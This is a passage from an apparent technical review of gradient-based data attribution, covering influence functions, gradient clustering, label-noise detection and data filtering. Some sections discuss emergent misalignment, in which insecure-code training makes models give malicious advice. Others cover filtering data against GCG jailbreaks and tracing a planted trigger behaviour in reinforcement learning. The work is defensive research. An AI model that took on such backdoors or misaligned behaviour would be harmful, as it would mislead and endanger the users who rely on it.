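Finding the groups more accurately did not always produce a better classifier. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 60.8% with ordinary training and 68.5% with GRASP. Two competing methods reached 69.2% and 75.2%, although their groups matched the true ones far less well than GRASP's did, with indices of 0.011 and 0.283. Training with the true groups gave 86.7%. On CivilComments, Zeng and colleagues report a rise from 46.6% to 68.0%. However, their table lists the same accuracies for GRASP, to four decimals, on Waterbirds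 with added outliers, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

Gradients shrink on examples that a network handles well. This isolates the badly handled examples, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it also hides differences among the rest. If a network has already learned two behaviours well, both groups of examples have short gradients and GRASP tends to merge them.

### Recovering two known teachers

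Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, look for groups of training examples that use different problem-solving strategies, so that they can make a language model try several strategies when it gets several attempts at a problem. Suppose one strategy solves a problem half the time and another never does. If the model tries each strategy twice, all four attempts fail 25% of the time. If it picks a strategy at random for each attempt, all four fail 32% of the time, and if it picks one at random and uses it for every attempt, all four fail 53% of the time.

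If the strategies are known, Wu and colleagues train a separate model on each group of examples, or one model with a different prefix for each group. If the strategies are unknown, they compute each example's gradient, reduce its dimension with a random matrix, and cluster the results. To test the clustering, they mixed solutions to mathematics problems from two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Clustering the gradients of a third model, with 1.5 billion parameters, matched solutions to their teachers with an F1 of 98.7%. Training with these clusters gave almost the same results as training with the true teacher labels.

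The result shows that gradients can separate text written by DeepSeek-R1 from text written by GPT-OSS-120B, which is easier than separating two hidden behaviours. The two models have distinct writing styles, and ordinary text clustering might have told them apart just as well. In *GradientSpace*, the similarity of two examples' gradients had little correlation with the similarity of their meanings, which gives some reason to think that gradients add information. But that doesn't show which kind of similarity is better at finding strategies.

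Wu and colleagues then clustered NuminaMath, a large set of mathematics solutions with no known groups. Training by cluster raised the share of problems solved within a given number of attempts by up to 10%. Some of this gain may come from simply splitting the data, since two models trained on different halves make different mistakes. On a number puzzle where the researchers knew which search algorithm each example used, a random split sometimes helped too, though less than splitting by algorithm. On NuminaMath, they compared training by cluster with standard training, so the result does not show how much of the gain a random split would have achieved.

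Gradient clusters also follow task types in programming data. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) checked 400 examples by hand and found that 82% matched their cluster's main task type, such as algorithms or database queries. The researchers used the same examples to determine each cluster's main type, so the figure is somewhat too high.

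### Gradient Atoms: several directions per example

A training example may teach arithmetic and a way of formatting the answer at once, but ordinary clustering assigns it to a single group. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, instead writes each gradient as a combination of a few shared directions, called atoms:

1. Compute the gradient of every example.
2. Use EK-FAC to keep the main directions of the gradients in each layer and divide each by the square root of its curvature, so that sharply curved directions don't dominate.
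3. Scale every gradient to length 1 and find a set of atoms such that each gradient is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them.
4. Score each atom's coherence, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples that use it most.
5. Convert an atom back into a change in the model's parameters, apply it, and see whether behaviour changes.

Rosser applied this to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 varied instructions. Of 500 atoms, only 43 had a coherence above 0.1, and only 5 of those were above 0.5. The five most coherent corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. The atoms reflected the form of the task more than its topic, so questions about history and science could share one. Rosser describes most of the other 457 as noise or overly broad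 mixtures.

The steering test used five atoms, with 100 questions for each. Rosser applied every atom in both directions at five strengths and counted how often the behaviour occurred.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Before steering | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
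| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise from 33% to 94% is good evidence that the bulleted-list atom affects that format. The drops to 0% are harder to interpret, because a large enough parameter change can damage a model generally, and the yes-or-no model became incoherent at high strengths. A comparison with random parameter changes of the same size would show how much of each drop is specific to the atom. The table reports the best of ten settings, so rises of 1 or 5 percentage points may be chance.

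Coherence predicted these effects poorly, since the atom that produced the largest increase barely passed the 0.1 threshold. Most of the behaviours are also matters of format that a text search can detect. One of them, which Rosser calls "systematic refusal", consists of asking the user for input missing from the request, not of refusing harmful requests.

### Groups can exist without explaining much variance

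An earlier search for clusters in gradients was much less successful. In *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning*, Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues (2020) wanted to estimate the average gradient from a few examples. If gradients form tight clusters, one example from each cluster, weighted by the cluster's size, gives a very accurate estimate. The researchers compared this method with drawing examples at random.

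Clustering did better than a random batch twice as large on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 it beat a random batch of the same size but usually not one twice as large. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs, it gave no visible improvement. The method exploited duplicated examples when the researchers added them to smaller datasets, so it can find clusters that are tight enough.

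*Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), a thesis that covers the same experiments, concludes that the gradients on ImageNet lack a clustered structure. The evidence doesn't establish this because, as Faghri and colleagues point out, clusters could exist along some directions and still leave the total variance almost unchanged.

Suppose that gradients have a variance of 1 within groups along each of 1,000 directions, and that two equal groups have means 6 standard deviations apart along one of them. The difference between the groups adds 9 to a total variance of 1,000, so separating them perfectly reduces the variance by only 0.9%. Yet a cut halfway between the means would misclassify only about one example in 700. Variance reduction is the right test for improving an estimate of the average gradient, but it can miss the groups an auditor is looking for.

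The language-model results therefore don't contradict the ImageNet one. They also come from fine-tuning data that mixes clearly different tasks or authors.

### Why a group's influence is not the sum of its members'

Once an analyst has found a group, they can estimate its effect by adding up its members' influence scores. The usual influence formula is additive in this way because it multiplies every gradient by the same inverse curvature. But removing many examples also changes the curvature, which this sum doesn't account for.

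Suppose a model fits a single value, the mean, to 100 measurements, and 30 of them average 1 above that mean. The influence formula predicts that removing one measurement lowers the mean by a hundredth of that measurement's deviation from the mean, so the predictions for the 30 add up to a drop of 0.30. Removing all 30 actually lowers the mean by 30/70, or about 0.43, because it also removes 30% of the loss's curvature, which the formula treats as fixed.

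Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) show in *Groups Don't Move as One* that the standard estimate of a group's influence is equivalent to replacing every member with the group's average. A total near zero can therefore mean either that no member matters much or that large effects cancel. They split a random tenth of MNIST into two clusters and estimated each cluster's influence on the ten digits. The estimates had opposite signs for several digits, and their cosine similarity across all ten was −0.46. The median across 100 such groups was −0.03, so strong opposition was not typical.

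Their correction accounts for the curvature that the removed examples contributed, and gives each cluster's effect its own weight. They tested it against a form of retraining that penalises departures from the original model's predictions. The table compares its R² with that of a simpler correction that gives the whole group's effect a single weight. R² is 1 when a correction perfectly predicts the changes in test loss.

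| Task | Share removed | Corrected, one weight for the group | Corrected, one weight for each of two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs or fish, logistic regression | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10, small image network | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

Even the correction with a single weight had a higher R² than the plain sum of the members' scores. The sum ranked groups accurately but estimated the size of their effects less accurately. But the groups were random samples, and errors could be larger for a group whose examples all teach the same thing.

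In the experiments, the sum was also less accurate for groups whose members' influence scores on a given test example varied more. This variance correlated with the error more closely than the total variance of the gradients did, because most of the total variance lies along directions that don't affect the test example.

### Tracing harmful answers back to insecure code

Other methods start from a harmful behaviour and look for the training examples responsible. One test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on examples of a narrow fault makes it harmful in unrelated ways. For example, a model trained to write code with security holes may give malicious advice about everyday problems. The code doesn't resemble that advice, so searching the data for harmful text would not find the cause.

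In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients link insecure code examples to the harmful answers of models trained on such code. They took two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, one based on Qwen and one on Mistral, and collected harmful answers from each to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. To save compute, their method uses only the last four blocks of the network, stores 64 numbers per layer, and does not correct for curvature.

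| Model that computes the gradients | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning | AUC with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

The highest figure, 0.865, is strong, but only one model reached it. Qwen's result was not far above chance, and when Reddy and colleagues gave it Mistral's harmful answers as the target, the ranking reversed, with secure code usually scoring higher than insecure code. The scores were also uninformative before fine-tuning, so this test could not have warned a developer in advance.

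The change may have another cause. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, so the score may partly reflect which examples a model has already seen. Scoring insecure examples held out of fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations.

### Filtering a large fine-tuning dataset

Reddy and colleagues also used the method to filter Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, before training. Computing the gradients with a small Qwen model took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses from a separate safety dataset. They then trained models on the rest and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request.

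| Model | All data | Filtered by a language model | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48.3% | 46.3% | 41.3% |

The table shows how often the attack succeeded. Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of up to 22%, but this figure is relative. For Qwen, the success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. Scores on tests of general ability changed little. The small Qwen model chose the examples for all three models, so the filter does not have to use the model it is meant to protect.

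Removing more data helped only up to a point. For Llama, attack success fell steadily to 30.3% as the filter removed up to 20% of the examples, but rose back to 39.0% when it removed 40%. The loss of safety training data may explain the rise. The filter discarded 39% of one subset of this data and 41% of another, about twice its overall rate, and at least one of the discarded examples was a plain refusal. Similarity to unsafe responses probably depends partly on the subject of the request, so the filter also removes examples that teach the model to refuse.

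It is less clear what else the filter detects. Mathematics solutions containing a Python error message were overrepresented among the removed examples by a factor of 1.7, and so were simple programming tasks in another subset. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance, but they did not remove any of these types separately to test this.

### A correlation of 0.87 that did not last

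Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tried to locate the cause of emergent misalignment in a dataset where the cause was already known. The dataset contained 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of harmless conversations. One of the methods, an influence function with damping, scored 0.87, which is neither an AUC nor the share of bad examples that the method found.

To calculate the score, Epifano removed one group of 685 examples at a time, retrained the model, and measured how much less likely it became to give 71 misaligned answers that the original model had given. The score is the rank correlation, across groups, between this drop and the sum of the group's influence scores. It came from only ten groups, which Epifano had also used to choose the method and its settings. Six of them were slices of an earlier gradient ranking, so they differed more than random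 groups would. The target was also narrow, because 67 of the 71 answers were to the same question about gender roles.

Epifano then fixed every choice and repeated the test on 20 new random groups.

| Score | Ten development groups | Twenty new groups |
|---|---|---|
| Damped influence function | 0.87 | −0.05 |
| EK-FAC influence | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| True labels of the bad advice | 0.15 | 0.04 |
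| Random numbers | −0.60 | 0.24 |

No method reached 0.5, the threshold Epifano set beforehand. The plain inner product did better than the damped influence function but hardly better than random numbers, so the results on the new groups are no reason to prefer either method.

These results don't prove that gradients are useless for this purpose either. A random group of 685 examples contains about 343 pieces of bad advice, give or take 13, so the groups were nearly interchangeable and even the true labels could not predict the outcome. A more direct measure is the share of bad advice among the 685 examples that the damped influence function ranked highest, which was 77% (526 examples), compared with 50% expected from random selection. A language model that read the examples found 684 out of 685 for a few dollars, while scoring the data with all the attribution methods took almost 12 hours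 on an H100 GPU.

### When removing the right examples changes little

Deleting harmful examples may not help much, even with a perfect list of them. In the main experiment, Epifano picked random portions of the bad advice and either deleted them or replaced each answer with a correct one. The table shows what share of the coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

| Share of bad advice treated | Deleted | Corrected |
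|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The original model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. If each example had contributed equally and independently, deleting half of the bad advice would have lowered the rate of misaligned answers by about 14 percentage points, but the rate fell by 2.2. The remaining half was enough to teach nearly the same behaviour, partly because Epifano kept the number of training steps constant.

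This redundancy may explain some other disappointing results. Epifano reports that Lee and colleagues removed the 10% or 25% of examples that attribution methods ranked highest for seven behaviours of OLMo 3, and that this was no better than removing random examples for six of the seven. Jaburi and colleagues had more success with emergent misalignment, but examples chosen by a safety classifier worked about as well. In the OLMo 2 probe study, the largest intervention worked better when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses than when they removed them.

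Corrections train the model to respond differently to the same prompts, but correct answers to other questions can work about as well. When Epifano trained the misaligned models for another 107 steps, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 2.4% with corrected answers to the original medical questions and to 2.5% with correct answers to different ones. The same amount of training on ordinary conversations lowered it only to 14.9%.

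## What else makes gradients disagree?

Gradients conflict in almost any dataset, including one with no wrong labels. An example's gradient may point against the rest because the example is rare or difficult, because its answer is short, or because the analyst compared it with too few others. The choice of layers, scaling and checkpoint can also make gradients that would otherwise agree conflict. An analyst can test most of these explanations before deleting any examples.

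### Conflict in ordinary training

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters on ordinary web text. Early in training, the loss abruptly began to fall more slowly. To find out why, they measured how far the changes in loss on individual tokens cancel:

D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of their absolute values

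If one token's loss falls by 3 and another's rises by 1, D is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. During the slowdown, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, so net progress fell from about 50% to 5% of the total change in loss. The average size of the changes fell much less, from 0.75 to 0.5. The gradients opposed each other strongly from the start and almost completely by the slowdown.

High conflict late in training is therefore weak evidence of bad data. An analyst can control for the stage of training by measuring a sample of trusted examples at the same checkpoint and checking whether the suspicious examples conflict more.

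Sampling noise can make gradients conflict even when all examples support the same change. Suppose every gradient has the same shared part, of length 1, plus random noise of length 10 spread evenly over 1,000 directions. About 17% of examples will then have a negative inner product with the mean of 10 other gradients, but only about 0.1% will if the mean is taken over 1,000 others. Repeating the comparison with several independent batches helps identify conflicts caused by noise, because the sign of the inner product then changes from batch to batch.

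### Rare and hard examples

Suppose a model learns whether birds can fly from 98 species that can and 2 penguin species that can't. If it has learned only to give every bird a 0.98 probability of flying, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is −0.02 for each flying species and 0.98 for each penguin species. A sparrow wrongly labeled "cannot fly" would also have a gradient of 0.98.

George and colleagues warned that the existing data may not be enough to distinguish a rare example from a mislabelled one, so the way to check is to collect more. Correctly labelled photographs of other penguins will have gradients that agree with those of the first two, while correctly labelled photographs of other sparrows will have gradients that oppose that of the mislabelled one.

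Hard examples need a different check. A small language model may give a probability of 0.1 both to the correct answer "408" for 17 × 24 and to the wrong answer "5" for 2 + 2, so the two answers have the same loss. A more capable model that has not trained on either example should give "408" a higher probability and "5" a lower one. This check works only if the second model is better at the task, and it does not help with questions of taste or value.

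### Different tasks and formats

One dataset may pair "Is Paris in France?" with "Yes", and another may pair it with "Yes, Paris is the capital of France." Both answers are correct, but after "Yes" the first trains the model to stop and the second trains it to continue. If adding an instruction such as "answer in one word" to the first dataset's prompt removes most of the conflict, the gradients disagreed because the prompt didn't specify the format.

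The mix of examples in a batch also affects conflict. In *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching*, Agrawal, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems from several sources, training on half of each batch. Fewer pairs of gradients conflicted when they chose examples jointly across sources than when they chose within each source separately. Average accuracy was 63.6% with joint selection, 62.6% with separate selection and 60.1% with random selection. The score they used to choose examples favours those whose gradients match the gradients of a validation set. Such examples tend to match each other, so the score can reduce conflict without penalising it directly.

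### Short and long answers

Most methods average the loss over an answer's tokens. *LESS* (2024) reports that this averaging gives shorter answers larger gradients. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) finds that the gradient norm falls roughly as 1/log T for an answer of T tokens.

*LESS* suggests that each token's gradient combines a part common to the whole answer with random noise, which averages out over many tokens. Suppose the common part has length 1 and the noise on each token has length 10. The averaged gradient then has a length of about √(1 + 100/T) for T tokens, or 3.3 for 10 tokens and 1.05 for 1,000. Its cosine similarity with the common part rises from 0.30 to 0.95. If different answers share this common part, the gradients of long answers will seem to agree with each other much more than those of short answers.

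Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, found this pattern in three kinds of training data.

| Data | Median answer length | Average cosine with the mean gradient |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 33 tokens | −0.02 |
| Short mathematics solutions | 159 tokens | 0.40 |
| Long reasoning solutions | 4,826 tokens | 0.71 |

These datasets differ in more than solution length, so Lee and colleagues also truncated the long solutions and recomputed the gradients. The mean direction accounted for 3% of the gradients' total squared length with 256 tokens, 17% with 1,024 tokens, and 46% with the full solutions.

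Short answers can also have an unusually high loss. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) traces part of this to the token that ends the answer, because a model trained mostly on long answers gives that token a low probability early in an answer. Raw gradient scores for safety risk therefore ranked very short answers highest, although these were not always the most harmful.

The best check is a control group of examples with the same length and loss. Lee and colleagues ranked 30,000 solutions by how well their gradients matched those of 50 solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They then repeated the ranking using unrelated solutions of similar length and loss in place of the 50. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86, so most of the original ranking did not depend on the AIME problems. GradSentry's reported results include no such control.

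Adjusting for length, loss and gradient norm lowered the correlation only to 0.70–0.79. Lee and colleagues lowered it to 0.28 by subtracting the mean gradient and removing the 50 directions of greatest variance. Removing 50 random directions instead made no difference. But removing the directions of greatest variance could be a mistake when searching for poisoned data, because Sever looks for poison along the direction of greatest variance.

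### Weighing conflict against information

An example that opposes the mean gradient may teach something the other examples don't. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, therefore weigh conflict against Fisher information, which here measures how much a gradient adds to the directions already covered by the chosen examples. A new example with gradient g adds

log(1 + α gᵀ(I + αF)⁻¹g)

where F is the sum of ggᵀ over the examples chosen so far, I is the identity matrix, and α is a positive constant. The conflict penalty is λ times the negative cosine between g and the chosen examples' mean gradient, or zero if the two point in broadly the same direction. At each step, SPICE adds the example with the highest information gain after subtracting the penalty.

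Suppose α is 1 and the first chosen gradient is (1, 0). An identical gradient and its opposite, (−1, 0), would each add log 1.5 = 0.41, because the formula ignores sign. A longer opposing gradient, (−3, 0), would add log 5.5 = 1.70. With the default λ = 0.1, the penalty for complete opposition is only 0.1, so SPICE would choose (−3, 0) over the other two. This helps keep informative examples that disagree with those already chosen, but a mislabeled example can also have a long opposing gradient.

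Chang and colleagues found that conflicting examples often carried substantial information, although those with more conflict usually added less. They used SPICE to select 10% of 97,500 instruction examples. Qwen2-7B averaged 58.0 on eight tests after training on this selection, compared with 56.4 after training on all the data and 55.9 with a method that maximises information alone. About half of the advantage over the information-only method came from one instruction-following test. For Llama 2 7B, the paper's table lists a gain of 1.8 points over training on all the data, but the averages in the same table, 31.1 and 30.8, differ by only 0.3.

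The experiments support the penalty better than the theory does. Chang and colleagues' proof uses squared inner products, so agreement and opposition count equally, and the proof doesn't justify penalising only opposition.

### Variation across an ensemble

Yuan and colleagues score each example by how consistently several models learn it. They train five LoRA adapters on GPT-2, a small language model, from different random starting values. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

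(G₁ − G₂)/G₁ × 1/V₂

where G₁ and G₂ are the example's average gradient norms after the first and second epochs, and V₂ is the variance of the norm across adapters after the second. If the average norm falls from 10 to 4 and the variance is 2, the score is 0.6/2 = 0.3. The method keeps the examples with the highest scores.

Language-model judges rated larger models trained on the top 5–15% at least as highly as those trained on random examples or on another filter's choices in 19 of 24 settings. Human annotators compared models trained on 10% of the data with models trained on all of it. The models trained on 10% won 44 comparisons and lost 37 in one test, and won 49 and lost 43 in another. These margins could be due to chance, but matching the results of the full data with a tenth of it is still useful.

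A high V₂ means that adapters trained on the same data have gradients of different lengths for this example. A wrong label, an ambiguous question or too little training could cause this. An analyst would have to correct the label, retrain the adapters and see whether the variance falls before attributing it to the label. The score also cannot detect opposing gradients, because it uses only their lengths.

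The score also depends on gradient size. Halving all of an example's gradient norms leaves the first factor unchanged but divides V₂ by four, so the score quadruples. Longer answers tend to have smaller gradients, so they may score higher. Yuan and colleagues do not report the lengths of the selected answers.

### Choices in the measurement

Sindlinger and colleagues normalise every gradient, scaling it to size 1, so that a few large ones don't dominate. In *LESS*, selecting examples by raw gradients favoured much shorter answers than selecting by normalised ones, and produced worse models. *LearnAlign* (2025) reports a similar bias in reinforcement learning. However, normalisation doesn't remove the effect of answer length on a gradient's direction. It also discards the gradient's size, and that size helps to reveal wrong labels midway through training.

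The choice of layers matters too. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added noise to language-understanding datasets, removed the 30% of examples with the worst influence scores, and retrained. Scores from middle attention layers worked better than scores from the first or last layers. Averaging scores across layers can hide a problem, since 5 and −5 average to zero. Combining each layer's ranking often worked better. But no layer is best for every purpose. The output layer worked well in the tests of GraCeFul and GradSentry, while the final layer did poorly in the label-swap audit.

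Gradients from several layers take a lot of memory, so researchers often compress them with a random matrix. The usual justification is a theorem that such a matrix approximately preserves distances. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that influence also depends on the inverse of the curvature, which the theorem does not cover. Without damping, they prove, the compressed gradients need at least as many dimensions as there are directions with non-zero curvature. With damping λ, the number needed grows with the effective dimension,

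sum over directions of curvature/(curvature + λ)

For 10 directions with curvature 100 and 1,000 with curvature 0.001, a damping of 1 lowers this figure from 1,010 to about 11. Even a plain cosine has an error of roughly 1/√k when gradients are compressed to k dimensions, or 0.09 for k = 128. A true cosine of 0.05 could easily appear negative, so an analyst should repeat the calculation with a different random matrix.

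The optimiser can change which examples conflict. With the earlier gradients (2, −0.5) and (1, 1), a plain gradient step on either example helped the other. If Adam divides updates along the two axes by 2 and 0.5, the second gradient gives an update proportional to (0.5, 2). Its inner product with the first gradient is zero, so the step neither helps nor harms the first example. Adam's updates still have the length bias, since *LESS* found that shorter answers produced larger Adam updates too.

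*Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and compared gradients every ten steps. The gradients' directions changed substantially at first and then stabilised, so one checkpoint after a short warm-up may be enough for selecting data. But the test used held-out examples, and the gradients of training examples can still change later as the model memorises their labels.

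### Attribution in online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, called rollouts. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give the same values. If all four rewards are equal, the values are all zero and the group contributes no gradient. The size of a step's gradient therefore depends heavily on how many of its groups had unequal rewards.

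*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how this can look like successful attribution. After a short warm-up on ten examples, the experiment used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier experiment, training without the boosted rollouts reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen rollouts had no effect, so the boosted rollouts were a real cause of the behaviour.

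Ranking the steps by gradient norm, which uses no information about the behaviour, identified the boosted rollouts with a precision of 0.39–0.42, compared with about 0.09 by chance. The best methods that compared gradients with the behaviour did about as well, and the norm matched or beat them on two of three training runs. Both approaches mainly separated early steps with varied rewards from the rest. Among early steps with a non-zero gradient, every method was close to chance because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

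Nautiyal then generated new rollouts from saved models and computed a gradient for each. Fluency, the average log-probability that the model gave to a rollout's tokens, predicted the planted word at least as well as the gradients did. The table shows the AUC after adjusting for fluency.

| Training run | Direction, one draw | Direction, fresh draw | Norm, one draw | Norm, fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
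| First | 0.486 | 0.446 | 0.726 | 0.667 |
| Second | 0.624 | 0.526 | 0.524 | 0.581 |
| Third | 0.629 | not tested | 0.737 | not tested |

In the second run, direction was clearly better than chance in one draw but not in the next draw from the same model. The confidence interval from a single draw does not include this variation. Anyone repeating such a test needs several training runs and several draws from each.

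The gradient from the planted word's own tokens had a more consistent direction. Its cosine similarity was 0.11–0.30 with a target built from responses that contained the word naturally, but between −0.11 and 0.00 with a target that placed the word at the start of a reply. Gradients of whole responses may therefore dilute a real signal, and an unrealistic target may miss it. The experiment tested only one small model and one planted word, so results could differ for behaviours that spread across a whole response.

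### Before deleting examples

Automatically deleting examples can damage performance on a rare topic while hardly changing the average. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 100 wrong labels and 200 correct examples about a rare disease. A filter removes 90% of the wrong labels, 60% of the disease examples and 2% of everything else. It deletes 404 examples, of which 90 are wrong and 120 concern the disease. If questions about the disease make up 2% of the test and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. A small improvement elsewhere would hide this drop, so developers should test rare topics separately.

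Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that scoring examples only by gradient norm may undervalue those needed for rare behaviours. Minority views face a similar risk, as the batch filter's effect on the nine-to-one vote showed.

Matched controls help show what a score detects. For each flagged example, an analyst can choose an unflagged one from the same source with a similar topic, length, loss and gradient norm, then compare the two groups' error rates. In the HH-RLHF audit, comparisons with similar loss and norm accounted for part of the apparent conflict.

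Permuting labels tests whether a group of labels is more consistent than chance. For example, an untrained model might predict 0.5 on ten similar preference pairs whose gradients all lie along one line. If nine labels favour the same kind of response and one favours the opposite, 9 of the 45 pairs of gradients conflict. After random label flips, about half would conflict on average, and only 2% of possible label assignments would give 9 or fewer conflicts. The labels therefore share a pattern, but the test can't show whether the tenth is a mistake. As in the test that shuffles annotators' names, the gradients should come from labels the model has not trained on.

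Human reviewers can look for the reason behind an outlier. They should see flagged and random examples in mixed order, without the scores, and be able to mark each label as right, wrong, or debatable. As in Min and colleagues' review, the random examples are essential because they show how many errors reviewers would find if the score weren't used to choose examples. Developers can then correct clear mistakes, add missing context to ambiguous prompts, and return debatable preferences to the original annotators.

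## Which methods do best on the same tests?

No method does best on every test. On tests with wrong labels, scores that follow examples through training have done well, and adding up gradient norms works about as well as more elaborate versions. On tests with backdoors, ordinary gradient attribution has often done little better than chance. Newer methods have done far better, but they start with an example of the bad behaviour or a set of trusted examples.

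### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

The model's stage of training can matter more than the choice of method. In the label-swap experiments, the loss did much worse than the audit on the final network, but at an early checkpoint it did slightly better than the audit did on the final network. If separate papers had reported the early loss result and the final audit result, the loss would have looked like the better score.

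The labels matter too. In the same experiments, TracIn's AUC with one kind of network varied by almost 0.15 between sets of labels.

Papers also report different metrics. AUC doesn't depend on how common the bad examples are, but precision does. For example, a filter might catch 90% of bad examples and wrongly flag 5% of good ones. If 20% of the data is bad, 82% of its flags are correct, compared with only 15% if 1% of the data is bad.

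A fair test gives every method the same bad examples, saved models and trusted data, and a similar amount of compute. It also checks whether training directly on the trusted data would work better. The examples used to choose a method's settings must be separate from those used to test it. In Epifano's experiment, the method that did best on the groups used for tuning failed on new ones.

### A shared benchmark for wrong labels

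In 2024, George and colleagues compared ten detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets, using the same features throughout. They used two kinds of model, linear classifiers and gradient-boosted decision trees, and trained about 3 million models across all the combinations of settings.

Each dataset had two sets of noisy labels. In one, every example had a 30% chance of receiving a label drawn at random from all the classes. In the other, the labels came from hand-written rules, so errors clustered where the rules failed or disagreed.

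The researchers measured AUC and also tested whether the detectors were useful. In one test, they corrected the 10% of labels that a detector rated least reliable and retrained the model. AGRA, the method described earlier that compares an example's gradient with the mean gradient of a batch, gave the most consistent improvement. It was the only one of the ten methods that compared gradients directly between examples. A version of Variance of Gradients adapted to linear models was also among the best.

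The results overlapped too much to show a clear winner, and the best detector varied between datasets. AGRA's lead is also weak evidence about neural networks, because it came from a linear classifier, where comparing gradients is close to comparing features.

A detector's performance on random errors poorly predicted its performance on rule-based errors. That is a serious problem for the many papers that test only random errors. Filtering was also less effective on the rule-based labels, but the share of wrong labels differed between the two versions too. In the 15 datasets with two classes, half of the randomly drawn labels are right by chance, so about 15% of the labels in the random version were wrong. The rule-based labels were wrong between 3% and 46% of the time.

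George and colleagues found that a higher AUC only mildly predicted a better classifier after filtering, partly because some examples are more useful for training than others. Filtering helped only when they chose its settings with clean validation data. When the validation data was noisy, the settings that scored best usually removed nothing, because a model that reproduces the errors does well on a validation set with the same errors. They suggest that clean data may be more useful for training than for choosing a filter's settings.

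### f-INE, TracIn, TRAK and influence functions

Influence scores can change when only the order of the training data changes. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (*f-INE*, 2025) moved one handwritten digit to a later position in training and found that its score fell sharply. They therefore define influence by how easily one can distinguish models trained with an example from models trained without it.

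Training hundreds of models would be too slow, so f-INE collects evidence at many points in training. At each point it measures how well a batch's gradients match the gradient of a test example, once for a batch that contains the training example and once for a batch that does not. This gives two sets of numbers. For any threshold between them, let α be the share of the first set that falls on the wrong side and β the share of the second. The separation is

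μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve. If 16% of each set falls on the wrong side, μ is about 2, as for two bell curves whose means are two standard deviations apart. The score is the largest μ over all thresholds.

The researchers changed 20% of the labels in MNIST and in CIFAR-10 and ranked examples by self-influence. On CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs, f-INE was about level with TracIn, and its average recall was 10.21% above TRAK's and 14.04% above that of influence functions. On MNIST, f-INE was again level with TracIn, and its recall was 13.85% above TRAK's and 3.83% above that of influence functions. TRAK therefore did better than influence functions on CIFAR-10 but worse on MNIST.

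f-INE's statistical machinery therefore gained almost nothing over TracIn's simple sum of squared gradient norms. Both methods use gradients from throughout training, including the period before the network memorises its wrong labels, which may explain their advantage over methods that examine only trained models.

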